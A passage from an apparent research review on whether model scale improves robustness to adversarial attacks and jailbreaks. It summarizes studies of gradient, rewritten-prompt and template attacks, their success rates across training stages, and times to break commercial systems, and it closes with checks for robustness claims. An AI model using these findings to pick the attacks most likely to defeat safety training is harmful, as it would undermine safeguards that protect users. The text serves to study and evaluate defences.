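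Finally, controlling for capability can hide a real effect. Suppose that training a model to check its own answers raises its truthfulness score from 60 to 70, and also raises its capability enough for the trend to predict a score of 69. The corrected gain is one point, although the method caused all ten. Comparing the same model with and without the method would show the full gain, so both figures are worth reporting.

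### Does scale make language models harder to attack?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) provide the most systematic evidence in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned language models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters to classify text, then attacked them by adding short strings of text chosen to cause errors. They counted only inputs that a model had classified correctly before the attack. On the spam task, the smallest and largest models in each family had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so accuracy can explain little of the difference in their robustness.

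Increasing size alone did not reliably make models more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model over 50 times larger than another was easier to fool. When the task was to identify the longer of two words, size made no difference.

Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. They were also more robust when the attacker moved the added text slightly, but no model was reliably protected when that text came at the start of the input. Most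 of these results are for classifiers. In a smaller test of whether chat models refused harmful requests, larger models were consistently more robust, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the models' earlier safety training.

Other recent results are mixed. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gave 21 models a few worked examples, some with wrong labels. Among models that could do the task at all, those with more capacity tolerated more wrong labels. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), 40 people attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, and the model was clearly least robust at the lowest level. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally and o3-mini hardly at all. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes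 of a reward model, which scores other models' answers, and found that the middle size was generally the most robust.

Training can greatly change how often attacks succeed against a model of a given size. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model at four stages of its training. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which each type of attack succeeded within ten attempts.

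| Latest training stage | Attack using the model's gradients (%) | Prompts rewritten by another model (%) | Fixed templates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 31 | 42 | 50 |
| Training on preferences | 52 | 75 | 67 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54 | 79 | 90 |

The first stage of fine-tuning provided most of the protection, and the later stages removed part of it. In another model, Qwen3-4B, training aimed at safety lowered the success rate of attacks using rewritten prompts from 98% to 75% but raised that of the gradient attack from 36% to 67%.

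Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needs. To succeed half the time with the gradient attack, an attacker needed 20 times as much computation against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against one with half a billion. Most of that increase probably comes from the extra computation needed to run a model 14 times as large. The gradient attack's success rate within ten attempts was 99% against the smaller model and 73% against the larger one. For the template attack, which takes little computation, the rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

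In commercial systems, targeted work seems to matter more for robustness than general capability does. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that a capability benchmark accounted for only 9.7% of the variance in robustness across models. His team took about ten minutes to break one system and over seven hours to break another released six months later. Davies credits investment in safeguards such as separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations. He notes that attack time is a rough measure, but within a single model, attacks took about five hours for certain biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful ones, a difference that is hard to explain by capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same 40-fold difference between the two systems and says that the institute found vulnerabilities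 in every system it tested.

### Checks for a robustness or safety claim

These results suggest several checks for anyone who claims that a method made an AI system more robust or safer:

1. **Compare the same model with and without the method.** Both versions need equal training time and tuning. DomainBed showed how easily a weak baseline can produce an apparent gain.
2. **Report general capability before and after.** If it rose, test whether a larger or longer-trained model without the method makes the same safety gain.
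3. **Use the trend where there is one.** With enough ordinary models, report both the distance above the trend and the plain change in the safety score. Where models scatter widely, as on the Camelyon17 tissue slides, the distance means little.
4. **Count independent models.** Ten sizes of one model family are weaker evidence than ten models from different developers, and a margin of error should reflect this.
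5. **Test under conditions that played no part in developing the method.** For a defence, these should include attacks redesigned to defeat it. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which such attacks broke 12 recent defences with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported almost no failures.
6. **Give the attacker's effort and break down the results.** Success after ten attempts and success after one are different levels of risk. An average can also hide a weak spot, since the computation needed to break a single model varied up to fivefold between types of harm in the Ehghaghi study.
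7. **Show that the test measures the risk in question, and repeat it on new models.** A developer who claims that a system is safer overall also needs to measure whether its dangerous capabilities have grown.
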